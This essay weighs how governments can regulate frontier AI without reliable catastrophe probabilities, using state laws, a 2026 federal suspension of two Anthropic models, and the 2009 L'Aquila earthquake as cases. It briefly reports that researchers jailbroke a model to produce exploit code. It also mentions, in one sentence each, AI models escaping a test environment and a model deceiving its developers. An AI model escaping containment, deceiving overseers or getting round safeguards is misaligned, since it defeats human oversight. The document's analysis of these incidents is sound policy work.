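Lawmakers who want to regulate frontier AI can't show how likely a catastrophe is, as astronomers could when they calculated a 3.1% chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth. Three states have passed laws anyway, a federal order took two of Anthropic's models offline for most of June 2026, and Anthropic's chief executive wants Congress to create a power to stop training runs. Supporters of each measure have to prove something very different about the risk.

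### Can a government act on p(doom)?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on these probabilities. Someone who gives odds on a horse race doesn't have to explain them, but an official who restricts what people may do must give reasons for any probability behind the restriction. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state should not limit freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject".

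They do not think anyone can supply those reasons for p(doom). Insurers can work from past accidents and astronomers from physics, but nothing in the past resembles extinction by AI, and nobody has a theory comparable to physics for how AI and its governance will develop. Estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

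A good track record doesn't settle which forecaster to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster is better. A forecaster could therefore put the chance of a one-in-a-million danger at 1% and still have an excellent record.

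Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to companies or individuals using such forecasts for their own decisions. They want governments to choose policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development because they think such restrictions would probably increase the risk.

Defenders of forecasting reply that this last claim is itself a forecast, and so is the word "negligible". Officials who refuse to use numbers still rely on their expectations, which are then harder for others to examine. A number can also show when opinion is shifting. In the winter of 2021–22, commentators disagreed about whether Russia would invade Ukraine. A crowd of online forecasters put the chance at 34% in mid-December and 70% on February 11, thirteen days before the invasion. But this example favours forecasting, because the forecasters could follow troop movements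 and everyone soon learned the outcome. Forecasters can build a similar record on nearer events in AI, but it won't show whether they are right about extinction.

The demand for reasons is a strong objection to a law that rests on a survey median, but a weaker one to restrictions in general, because Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof only on people who want to restrict AI. People whom an AI system might kill never agreed to that risk, and a government that lets the work continue owes them reasons too. Officials can answer both the people they restrict and the people at risk better with specific evidence than with p(doom). For example, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026, and people can accept that as a reason for oversight whatever probability they put on extinction.

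### Belief and plausibility

Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks part of the trouble is asking for a single number. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), he suggests that officials also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. Risk analysts call the first answer belief. Subtracting the second from 100% gives plausibility.

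Lohn explains belief and plausibility with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. You know of one star on six sides, so your belief that a star will come up is 1/6. The three unseen sides could also have stars, so the plausibility is 4/6. If you had to give a probability, you might say 1/3, the share of stars among the sides you have seen.

Now take two experts who both say that the chance of extinction is 25%. One thinks the evidence is complete, with a quarter of it pointing to extinction and three quarters pointing the other way. For this expert, belief and plausibility are both 25%. The other gives 0.1% to the evidence for extinction and 0.3% to the evidence against, and says that the remaining 99.6% is ignorance. The known evidence still divides one to three, which gives the same probability:

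0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 25%.

But this expert's belief is 0.1% and their plausibility is 99.7%.

Suppose a law would be worth passing if the probability of catastrophe were anything above 10%. The first expert's answer supports passing it now, and more research would be unlikely to change that. Under the second expert's answer, the law could be badly needed or nearly pointless, which is a reason to gather better evidence first. But if that evidence can't be obtained in time, belief and plausibility don't determine whether the legislature should pass the law.

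Lohn admits that the two new numbers are also attempts to quantify the unknowable, and that experts have less practice giving them. A plausibility of 99.7% could frighten officials into doing more than the evidence supports. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly complain that the second expert has still given no reasons. Still, the expert has had to admit how little they know, which the 25% alone did not show.

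### What a 1% risk is worth

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) asks how much a country should spend if it accepts a given estimate of the risk. US agencies value a life at around $10 million when they assess safety rules. Jones calculates that an average American should therefore be willing to pay 1% × $10 million, or $100,000, to remove a 1% risk of death. That is more than the country's annual output per person, about $85,000. Spread over 10 to 20 years, the $100,000 is roughly 5% to 10% of income a year. The calculation includes only people alive now.

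Spending might not reduce the risk much, so Jones adds two assumptions about its effectiveness. In the main version of the model, spending can never remove more than half of the risk, and spending an entire year's national output would remove half of that removable part. The model also assumes that the danger arrives once, after ten years. Under these assumptions, the best policy in the model is to spend 15.8% of national output every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

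It recommends spending nothing when, approximately,

ξ × T × W < 1.

Here ξ is the share of the removable risk that spending a year's output would eliminate, T is the number of years of spending, and W is what people would pay to eliminate all the removable risk, measured in years of income. In the main version W is about 0.6, so the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If spending were a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6 and the best budget would be zero, even though everyone still faced a 1% risk of death. The best budget would also be zero if the risk were 0.1%.

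Nobody has measured these quantities, so Jones ran ten million simulations. Each drew values at random, with equal probability across each range: the initial risk from 0% to 2%, the removable share from 0% to 100%, ξ from 0% to 99%, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the time until the danger from 5 to 20 years. The best budget averaged 8.1% of output a year. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. When Jones raised the upper limit on the initial risk to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, and the best budget was zero in only 12.8% of simulations.

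These budgets look too large, because the model in the March 2025 draft appears to compare the benefit of ten years of spending with the cost of only one. Ten years at 15.8% is about 1.6 years of income. Even at $56,000 a year, the figure Jones uses for consumption per person, that is about $88,000 each. The spending lowers each person's chance of dying by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. Counting the cost of all ten years removes T from the condition. The product is then 0.3, and optimal spending in the main version of the model is zero.

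With that correction, and with the model's exact formula instead of the approximation, spending becomes worthwhile at an initial risk of about 2.4%. Published estimates of p(doom) fall on both sides of that figure. Jones's argument would still support a large budget for someone who accepts a 10% risk or gives much weight to future generations, but it no longer shows that a 1% risk is enough to justify spending.

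The correction has little bearing on cheap measures. Jones's main version assumes that spending a year of American output, around $30 trillion, would remove a quarter of the total risk. If the risk is 1% and the loss is the $3,400 trillion used earlier, a law that costs $300 million needs to remove only about 1/110,000 of the risk to be worth its cost.

### State laws that buy information

The state laws place a light burden on developers. California's SB 53 requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, and to follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, makes similar demands of developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue but gives them only 72 hours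 to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 goes further: Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

A legislator who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and one who puts it at 30% can both vote for any of these laws. The laws also come close to passing Narayanan and Kapoor's test, since incident reports would be useful for ordinary failures even if extinction were impossible. But the laws do little to force a company to be safe. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company the law covers. A company that published a weak framework and followed it might owe no fine.

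The value of this information depends on what people can do with it. A report that a model deceived its developers might lead customers to leave or a legislature to pass a stricter law, but officials can't use it to stop the model unless they have the power to do so. Much of the value of the state laws therefore depends on other powers, and using those powers requires stronger evidence.

| Measure | Cost if the danger turns out to be tiny | What its supporters need to show |
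|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and incident reports | Paperwork | Serious failures are possible, and outsiders would not otherwise hear of them |
| Independent audits | Fees and staff time | Companies' own accounts may be wrong or incomplete |
| Short suspension of a released model | Some weeks of lost use | This model is dangerous in a way that the suspension would reduce |
| Blocking a training run | Months or years of delayed benefits, and perhaps a lead lost to another country | A model that nobody has built yet is likely enough to be dangerous |

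The last row is the hardest to satisfy because officials can't test a model that doesn't exist. They have to extrapolate from earlier models, and the result may depend heavily on whose forecast they trust.

### The suspension of Fable and Mythos

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organizations, for finding and fixing software weaknesses.

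Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The order gave no details of the national security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed, or "jailbroken", Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested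 could produce the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and had seen the report, thought the government's response was "way out of line" with what was in it, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

#### A doubtful legal basis

No statute gives the federal government a general power to withdraw an unsafe AI model. The Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the order took the form of an "is informed" letter, which the department can use to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence. The letter cited a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a regulation about exports that might serve military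 intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Neither fits well. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the order covered foreigners of every nationality. A more basic question is whether someone who sends a question to an AI model and reads the answer has received an export. Exporting technology normally means handing over something like source code or a design, and a Fable user never sees the numerical weights that make up the model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power.

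The government's best answer is probably distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a rival model on the replies. Anthropic has warned that foreign laboratories copy its models' abilities this way. But Harvard Law Review compares distillation to reconstructing source code from a finished program, which is also possible but takes a lot of work. Export rules do not treat sharing the finished program with a foreigner in the United States as an export.

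#### The reversal

On June 26, the department allowed a list of trusted organizations to use Mythos again. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

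The government could easily reverse its decision because both models run on computers that Anthropic and its partners control. If Anthropic had published the weights, as some developers do, no order could have recalled every copy. Even so, the suspension had lasting effects. A filter still gets in programmers' way. On the day of the partial reversal, another AI developer announced that it would at first release its new models only to a small group of partners, which the government had requested but no law required.

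#### Was the stop worth it?

Suppose the suspension cost $1 billion in lost use and an attack with Fable's full hacking ability would do $50 billion of damage. If the suspension removed half of the risk of that attack, it was worth its cost as long as the probability of the attack without it was above 4%. If attackers could do almost as well with other models, so that the suspension removed only a hundredth of the risk, it was not worth its cost even if the attack was otherwise certain.

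Anthropic's defence mainly addressed this second possibility. The company never claimed that Fable's safeguards were perfect, and it expected someone eventually to find a jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities. It argued that this particular jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, so stopping Fable achieved very little.

Officials may not have known that on June 12. Suspending access for a few days while experts checked the report would have been easy to defend, since the first days did little harm and the experts could have found something alarming. Eighteen days is harder to defend, particularly because the order also took Mythos away from organizations that were using it to protect their software. For two weeks the suspension may have helped attackers more than it hindered them.

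Anthropic objected to the procedure as well as the evidence. It wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in statute that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Other developers cannot know what would get their own models suspended if the government sends a secret letter to one company and publishes no standard.

### Evidence that companies control

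In June the evidence against Fable came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and also sells its own models. Most of the public evidence in Fable's favour came from Anthropic, whose product was under review. This included Anthropic's report that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, found both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

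A regulator's dependence on the developer is hard to avoid. The developer has the unreleased models and the records of how it trained them. It also decides which dangerous behaviours to test for and has the computing power to run the tests. A regulator can test a released model from outside, but the developer may use a much stronger one internally for months before releasing it. The regulator also can't easily tell whether a company ran twenty tests and reported only the fifteen that went well.

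Companies have an obvious reason to report good news. Bad news may be unreliable too, since a developer can gain from a report that a competitor's model is dangerous. Neither problem means the reports are false. Outside experts can check Anthropic's claim about weaker models, for example, because those models are for sale.

One proposed remedy is embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within a company with roughly an employee's access. They could watch a training run, see models used only internally, and ask the staff what worries them. They could also check whether the company had reported every incident the state laws cover. Anthropic has begun working with some, and Amodei writes that a White House agreement on superintelligence recommends similar steps for the whole industry.

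In the earlier made-up example, testing cost the regulator so much more than the developer that, at a 5% probability of catastrophe, the regulator should neither test nor act. If embedded evaluators lowered the regulator's cost to the developer's, the probability above which it should test would fall from about 7% to about 2.4%. The regulator should then test, even though it still considers catastrophe fairly unlikely.

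How much evaluators achieve will depend on whom they may tell about their findings. An evaluator who needs the company's permission to reveal an alarming finding can do little more than the company's own safety staff. OpenAI's dispute with the three researchers it dismissed shows how contentious limits on disclosure can be. A company that hosts evaluators voluntarily can also end the arrangement when the findings become awkward. A law could solve both problems by guaranteeing access and requiring evaluators to report serious dangers to the government.

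### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

Amodei's essay of November 30 outlines such a law. It would require frontier developers to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also limit how fast AI could improve itself. The government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These last provisions would go far beyond the voluntary measures that Anthropic announced the same day.

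The proposals had a cool reception outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called them "regulatory capture", which is when an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the rules serve the industry instead of the public. Critics on the left had already raised this objection in September, after Amodei's first essay. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but notes that Amodei is asking everyone to slow down while his own company is winning.

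A leading company could profit from these rules in at least two ways. Audits and risk assessments cost a small developer a larger share of its revenue than they cost Anthropic. If every developer must slow down, the leader may also keep its lead. But the proposals would also hurt Anthropic. A required wait before using a stronger model would most hurt the company with the strongest one, and a government that can block training could block Anthropic's. A company's motive for proposing a rule is a poor guide to the rule's merit, because a rule can benefit both the public and the company that suggested it.

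Congress can reduce the first problem by exempting small companies, as New York's revenue threshold does. A subtler kind of capture is harder to prevent. In June, Anthropic offered the government evaluations and tools to use across the industry, along with computing power and staff for government testing. Officials who accept will learn more about AI, but they may also adopt Anthropic's view of which dangers to look for and overlook the others. Funding the government's own testers would protect against this better than excluding companies from the debate, since the companies know things that nobody else does.

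Critics who worry only about companies capturing the government overlook another risk raised by the suspension. An administration that can stop a product by private letter could use that power to reward friendly companies and punish others. Even people who don't believe this happened in June have reason to want published criteria before Congress creates a stronger power.

### When the regulator is wrong

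A power to block training would do harm if officials misjudged the risk in either direction. Suppose that blocking a training run does 5 units of harm, mostly by delaying benefits such as new medicines, and halves the probability of a loss of 100 units. Blocking then does more good than harm on average only if that probability would otherwise be above 10%.

| True probability | Regulator's estimate | Decision | Expected cost | Expected cost of the right decision |
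|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 15% | Block | 6.5 | 3 |
| 15% | 3% | Allow | 15 | 12.5 |

In this example, a regulator who overestimates the risk wastes 3.5 and one who underestimates it wastes 2.5, so overestimating is the worse mistake. That changes if the danger is much larger than anyone thought. A needless block can never waste more than 5, while allowing a run that was certain to end in disaster would waste 45.

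That limit of 5 holds only if blocking does no harm beyond delaying the benefits. If the researchers move to a country with weaker rules, or a less careful rival takes the lead, an overcautious regulator increases the risk it meant to reduce. A false alarm can also make the next warning less credible, as Neustadt and Fineberg feared after swine flu. Deaths from a disease that AI would have helped to cure matter as much as deaths from an accident, even though nobody will be able to identify the victims.

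Courts correct some of these mistakes. On June 23 a legal technology company that used Fable and had staff in Canada sued to overturn the suspension, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The company regained access to the model about a week later, far sooner than a judge would normally decide such a case. American courts can usually strike down an agency's decision if the agency gave no good reasons for it, but the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from that kind of review. Challengers have to show that officials went beyond the law or violated the Constitution. If Congress creates a power to block training, it could require officials to state their evidence and let a court examine it quickly. This would answer much of Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint without requiring anyone to agree on p(doom).

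Courts are better at correcting too much regulation than too little. A company that can't do a training run because of regulation knows it has been harmed and can afford lawyers, but someone who faces a slightly higher chance of dying because the government did nothing will usually find it hard even to bring a case.

Elected politicians can respond to both kinds of mistake. On June 18, a bipartisan group of House members wrote to Lutnick demanding the legal justification for the suspension, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Congress Demands Legal Justification for Fable 5 Export Controls* (2026). In November, voters gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January 2027. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Republicans had done little to regulate AI and that Democratic leaders have joined calls for a bill.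 Trump has dismissed such calls. If he vetoed a bill, Congress would need two thirds of both houses to override him.

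## L'Aquila, 2009: one earthquake hazard, three audiences

In 2011 seven men went on trial for manslaughter over what they had said, or failed to say, in the week before the 2009 earthquake that killed 309 people in and around the Italian city of L'Aquila. Seismologists, civil protection officials and residents had all faced the same hazard that week. The seismologists had to decide what the evidence allowed them to say, the officials whether to evacuate anyone, and the residents where to sleep.

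### "No danger"

Small earthquakes became more common around L'Aquila in January 2009. Residents felt many of them, and some schools evacuated. Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician who measured radon gas, added to the alarm by telling the media that larger earthquakes were coming. At least two of his predictions were false alarms, according to *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, Chen et al., 2011), the report of an international commission that the Italian government set up after the disaster. The strongest tremor so far, with a magnitude of 4.1, struck on March 30.

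The next day Guido Bertolaso, who ran Italy's Civil Protection Department, convened the national commission on major risks. Its experts concluded that there was no reason to consider a run of small earthquakes "a sure precursor of a strong event". That was true. Only six of Italy's 26 major earthquakes in the previous 60 years had followed foreshocks, and many swarms of small earthquakes had not led to a larger one, according to GNS Science's *L'Aquila convictions about science communication, not about quake prediction*. But the tremors could still make a strong earthquake much more likely.

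Residents heard a more comforting message from Bernardo De Bernardinis, Bertolaso's deputy, who told a television reporter that scientists saw "no danger because there is an ongoing discharge of energy" (translation from SBS's *L'Aquila charges leave earthquake scientists on shaky ground*). He also encouraged people to stop worrying and have a glass of wine, according to Times Higher Education's *Lessons from the L'Aquila earthquake* (2013). He gave the interview shortly before the meeting, so he can't have been reporting its conclusion.

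The theory about energy was wrong. An earthquake two magnitudes larger than another releases about a thousand times as much energy, so a few dozen small ones hardly reduce the energy available for a big one. Franco Barberi, the commission's vice president, asked the other experts at the meeting what they thought of the idea, and none replied, according to *Appeals court overturns manslaughter convictions of six*.

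Two more tremors shook the city in the hours before the main earthquake, which struck at 3:32 a.m. on April 6 with a magnitude of 6.3. Some residents had gone outside, as people there traditionally did after a strong tremor. PreventionWeb's *Ten years after the 6 April 2009 L'Aquila earthquake* suggests that the death toll could have been much higher if they had stayed inside. Others stayed in bed, and some of their relatives later blamed the official reassurances.

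### A large rise in a tiny probability

Seismologists distinguish a prediction, which states whether an earthquake will happen in a given place and period, from a forecast, which gives a probability. Nobody can reliably predict large earthquakes, but forecasts are possible because earthquakes cluster. According to *Time-Dependent Risk Estimation and Cost-Benefit Analysis for Mitigation Actions* (van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi, 2009), a moderate earthquake has a 2% to 5% chance of setting off another at least as large. Much larger ones are rarer, since earthquakes usually become about ten times less frequent with each one-point increase in magnitude.

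*Short-term probabilistic earthquake risk assessment considering time-dependent b values* (Gulia, Tormann and colleagues, 2016) calculates what forecasters could have said about L'Aquila. It estimates that an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 or more strikes the area about once in 1,200 years, or about a 0.0002% chance on an ordinary day. (The paper prints 0.002%, but that doesn't fit its other figures.) Just before the disaster, the daily chance under standard forecasting models was 0.005% to 0.01%. The upper figure is about 50 times the normal level, but it still meant a 99.99% chance that the next day would pass without such an earthquake.

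They also tried a newer method, which accounts for the mix of small and large tremors. In the last week before the earthquake, tremors became only about 4.6 times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude, instead of the usual ten. They extended that pattern to magnitude 6.3 and got a daily chance of 0.45%, more than 2,000 times normal.

Relative risk compares a danger with its usual level, while absolute risk is the probability itself. People told only that the risk has risen fiftyfold may expect an earthquake tomorrow, but if they are told only that it is 0.01%, they may not realize it has changed. Decisions depend on the absolute risk and on who is deciding. The table shows how much spending a day elsewhere would be worth to different residents, using Gulia and colleagues' value of $1 million per life. It assumes a strong earthquake would kill 10% of people in the weakest buildings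 and 0.1% of those in sound ones. The average death rate is based on the actual toll of 309 and the city's population of about 72,000.

| Daily chance of the earthquake | Weak building | Average resident | Sound building |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002% (ordinary day) | 20 cents | 1 cent | Under 1 cent |
| 0.01% (standard model, just before the earthquake) | $10 | 43 cents | 10 cents |
| 0.45% (newer method, at the same time) | $450 | $19 | $4.50 |

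Gulia and colleagues considered evacuation costs of $20, $50 and $500 per person per day. At $50, evacuating the whole city is worthwhile only if the daily chance is above about 1.2%, more than twice even the newer method's estimate. At that rate, which comes to $3.6 million a day, an evacuation that began when the tremors picked up in January would have cost about $324 million over three months, more than this calculation's $309 million value for all the lives lost.

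A resident of a weak building could sleep elsewhere, which is much cheaper and might avoid half of the day's risk. When that risk is 0.01%, halving it is worth $5 to the resident. If a night in the car or at a relative's sturdier house is $3 worth of trouble, they should go. On an ordinary night the benefit would be 10 cents, so they should stay at home. A neighbour in a sound building should stay at home on both nights. So officials could reasonably refuse to evacuate the city and still have good reason to tell some residents to sleep elsewhere.

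In the first study of this kind, *When are mitigation actions warranted*, van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi (2010) combined earthquake forecasts with a cost-benefit analysis and similarly found that evacuation is rarely worth its cost. They recommended concentrating on the weakest buildings and those on the poorest soil. According to Gulia and colleagues, the rise in risk before the L'Aquila earthquake was too small to justify evacuating even vulnerable buildings under that study's criteria. With the newer method, however, the expected benefit of evacuating the weakest buildings three days before the earthquake exceeded a cost of $50 per person per day.

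Gulia and colleagues got that result knowing where and when the earthquake had happened, so it doesn't show that a chance was missed. They say the method first needs testing on many other sequences, including ones that did not lead to a large earthquake. *When is the probability of a large Earthquake too small?* (Marzocchi, Iervolino and colleagues, 2015) describes a swarm at Pollino in southern Italy that lasted more than a year and peaked at magnitude 5.0 without a destructive earthquake. Following the method would have meant evacuating weak buildings in L'Aquila for three days, but it might have meant evacuating them in Pollino for months.

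### How much evidence does "no danger" need?

In philosophy, inductive risk is the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

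Rudner's argument in effect applies the cost-loss rule to a statement. If De Bernardinis had wrongly warned people in weak buildings, they would have lost a night's sleep, whereas wrongly reassuring them could kill them. With the figures above, an official should tell people in weak buildings that they are safe at home only if the daily chance of a strong earthquake is below 0.006%. For people in sound buildings, the limit is 0.6%, a hundred times higher. De Bernardinis was talking to both groups, and at a daily chance of 0.01%, "stay at home" was good advice only for those in sound buildings.

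Richard Jeffrey would have taken this as a reason for scientists not to give such advice. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), he argued that scientists should report the probability of a hypothesis and let others decide, rather than accept or reject it themselves, because the same hypothesis matters to people with different things at stake. For example, no single verdict on whether a batch of polio vaccine is safe can suit both a doctor about to inject a child and a vet about to inject a monkey.

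A week before the L'Aquila meeting, scientists in California did roughly what Jeffrey recommends. On March 24, 2009, a magnitude 4.8 earthquake struck close to the southern end of the San Andreas fault. Within hours, a council of experts told the state's emergency agency that the chance of a major earthquake over the next several days might have risen to between 1% and 5%, 100 to 500 times the usual level. The council added that the chance would fall quickly. No major earthquake followed, which was consistent with the estimate. The statement was less useful to residents than it could have been, because the agency took a full day to pass it to its local offices and the state issued no formal public advisory.

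Rudner had already pointed out that scientists can't avoid accepting claims by reporting only probabilities, since a scientist who reports a probability of 0.01% has accepted that 0.01% is the right figure. Heather Douglas developed the point in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), arguing that the consequences of error also bear on earlier choices, such as how to classify ambiguous data. In studies of whether dioxin causes cancer, for example, experts looked at the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which showed tumours. Counting more of the doubtful slides as tumours raises the risk of a false alarm but lowers the risk of missing a real danger.

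The difficult choice at L'Aquila would have been how much weight to give each forecasting method. Suppose forecasters had had both methods in April 2009 and wanted to report a single probability. If they gave the untested method a weight of 5%, the combined probability would be about 0.03%, and evacuating a weak building would be worth $32 per person per day. With a weight of 10%, the probability would be about 0.05% and the benefit $54. An evacuation costing $50 per person per day would therefore be worthwhile only with the 10% weight, and the forecasters could not have determined which weight was right from the data available at the time.

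Jeffrey's defenders can answer that forecasters should publish both estimates and explain how far they trust each. That would at least let others see the judgement, though forecasters would still have to decide which methods are good enough to publish. Requiring years of testing first prevents false alarms but means ignoring some real warnings. So Douglas seems right that scientists can't entirely avoid weighing the consequences of error. But the problem at L'Aquila was much simpler, because nobody gave residents a probability. They received only a verdict, and the reason given for it was false.

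### When people stop listening

Officials who have just dealt with two false alarms have reason to worry that another will make people ignore their warnings. Roulston and Smith's *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* applies the cost-loss rule to this worry. Answering the boy costs the villagers $60 worth of work, and a wolf would eat $600 worth of sheep, so the boy should shout whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10%, even though most of his alarms may be false. The villagers' mistake was to stop coming after two or three false alarms.

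Roulston and Smith then assume that people behave like the villagers. In the simplest version of their model, the share of people who respond to a warning equals the probability at which the forecaster issues it. If the boy shouts when the chance of a wolf is 10%, a tenth of the villagers come, and if he waits until it is 60%, three fifths do. If every forecast probability from 0% to 100% is equally common, it is best for the boy to wait until about 59%, although each villager would be better off responding at 10%. Waiting cuts the village's average loss by more than a quarter compared with shouting at 10%. When precautions are very cheap, the best threshold is 58%, close to the 60% that Britain's weather service used for early warnings of severe weather.

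For earthquakes, this strategy of raising the warning threshold would mean never warning anyone, because short-term forecasts rarely exceed a few percent. Roulston and Smith found that it helps little when high probabilities are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms, reducing the average loss by less than 5% in the cases they describe. They also admit nobody knows how the share of people who respond depends on the threshold.

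A forecaster with only one signal must either send it to everyone or keep quiet. Raising the threshold for sending it protects the forecaster's credibility, but the people with the most to lose, such as residents of weak buildings, then aren't told about smaller risks they would have wanted to know about. Publishing a probability avoids part of this problem, because a quiet day doesn't turn a forecast of "0.01% tomorrow" into a false alarm. People could still tire of hearing such forecasts for three months.

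### What the courts punished

Prosecutors accused De Bernardinis and six scientists of giving "inexact, incomplete and contradictory information". UNDRR's *Earthquake prediction comes under scrutiny as scientists' trial opens in Italy* quotes this phrase, but wrongly states at the start that the scientists were on trial for failing to predict the earthquake. Many people made the same mistake, and Alexander (2014), in *Communicating earthquake risk to the public*, calls the trial one of the most misunderstood developments in recent science.

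In 2012 the judge, Marco Billi, convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison. ScienceAlert reports that Billi blamed them for a "superficial, approximate and generic" analysis of the risk, not for failing to predict the earthquake. According to Physics World, he also held that they had knowingly taken part in a "media operation" ordered by Bertolaso.

At the appeal in 2014, the scientists' lawyers argued that nobody had proved a causal link between the meeting and what residents did, and that the scientists were not responsible for De Bernardinis's statements, according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*. The prosecutor, Romolo Como, noted the silence after Barberi's question about the discharge of energy and asked, "Why didn't anyone object to this?" The judges acquitted all six scientists and cut De Bernardinis's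 sentence to two years. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions on November 20, 2015 (Cartlidge, 2015). A separate court acquitted Bertolaso in 2016, according to ANSA's *Bertolaso acquitted in L'Aquila quake trial* (2016).

In the end, the courts punished one official for reassuring the public, and nobody for failing to predict the earthquake, for a hasty analysis or for keeping quiet at the meeting. The criminal law should probably stop there, since experts who risk prison for a poor discussion will be reluctant to advise governments. Como's question is still a good one, because Jeffrey's division of labour works only if someone corrects an official who gets the science wrong, and the people at that meeting were best placed to do so.

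The convictions changed behaviour while they stood. In January 2013, officials in the Garfagnana area of Tuscany told people to leave their homes after a warning from seismologists, but no strong earthquake came that night. The new head of Civil Protection blamed the L'Aquila sentence for the alarm. The department's spokeswoman said that scientists who put a risk between zero and 40% would now report 40%, even if they believed it was closer to zero. Scientists had more to fear from raising a false alarm before the trial, but afterwards it was safer for them to exaggerate. An exaggerated estimate is also of little use to residents deciding where to sleep.

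### Deciding before the next swarm

The international commission published its recommendations in October 2009, before the prosecution began. Bertolaso had appointed its members, and Mauro Dolce, who later became a defendant, helped brief them. The introduction to their full report lists several accurate statements officials made before the earthquake but omits the "no danger" interview.

The recommendations in the International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting's *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2009) would nevertheless have prevented much of what went wrong. The report called for an independent panel of experts, and for officials to agree in advance which probabilities would trigger which measures. It also recommended publishing forecasts continuously, including in quiet periods, so that people would learn what a normal figure looks like. If officials had published 0.0002% every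 day for years, they would have found it hard to describe 0.01% as "no danger".

California already had such thresholds. Since 1991 it has graded the chance of a major earthquake on the southern San Andreas fault within three days, from level D (0.1% to 1%) to level A (above 25%). By 2011 the probability had never reached level A, and the state didn't normally issue a formal alert for level D. On this scale, the standard models' estimate for L'Aquila would have been below level D, while the newer method's figure would have been in level C if it had lasted three days.

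Italy's national geophysics institute later built a system that estimates the probability of earthquakes across the country over the next week and updates it every day. At first the institute sent these forecasts to the Civil Protection Department and not to the public, so residents still depended on officials to interpret them.

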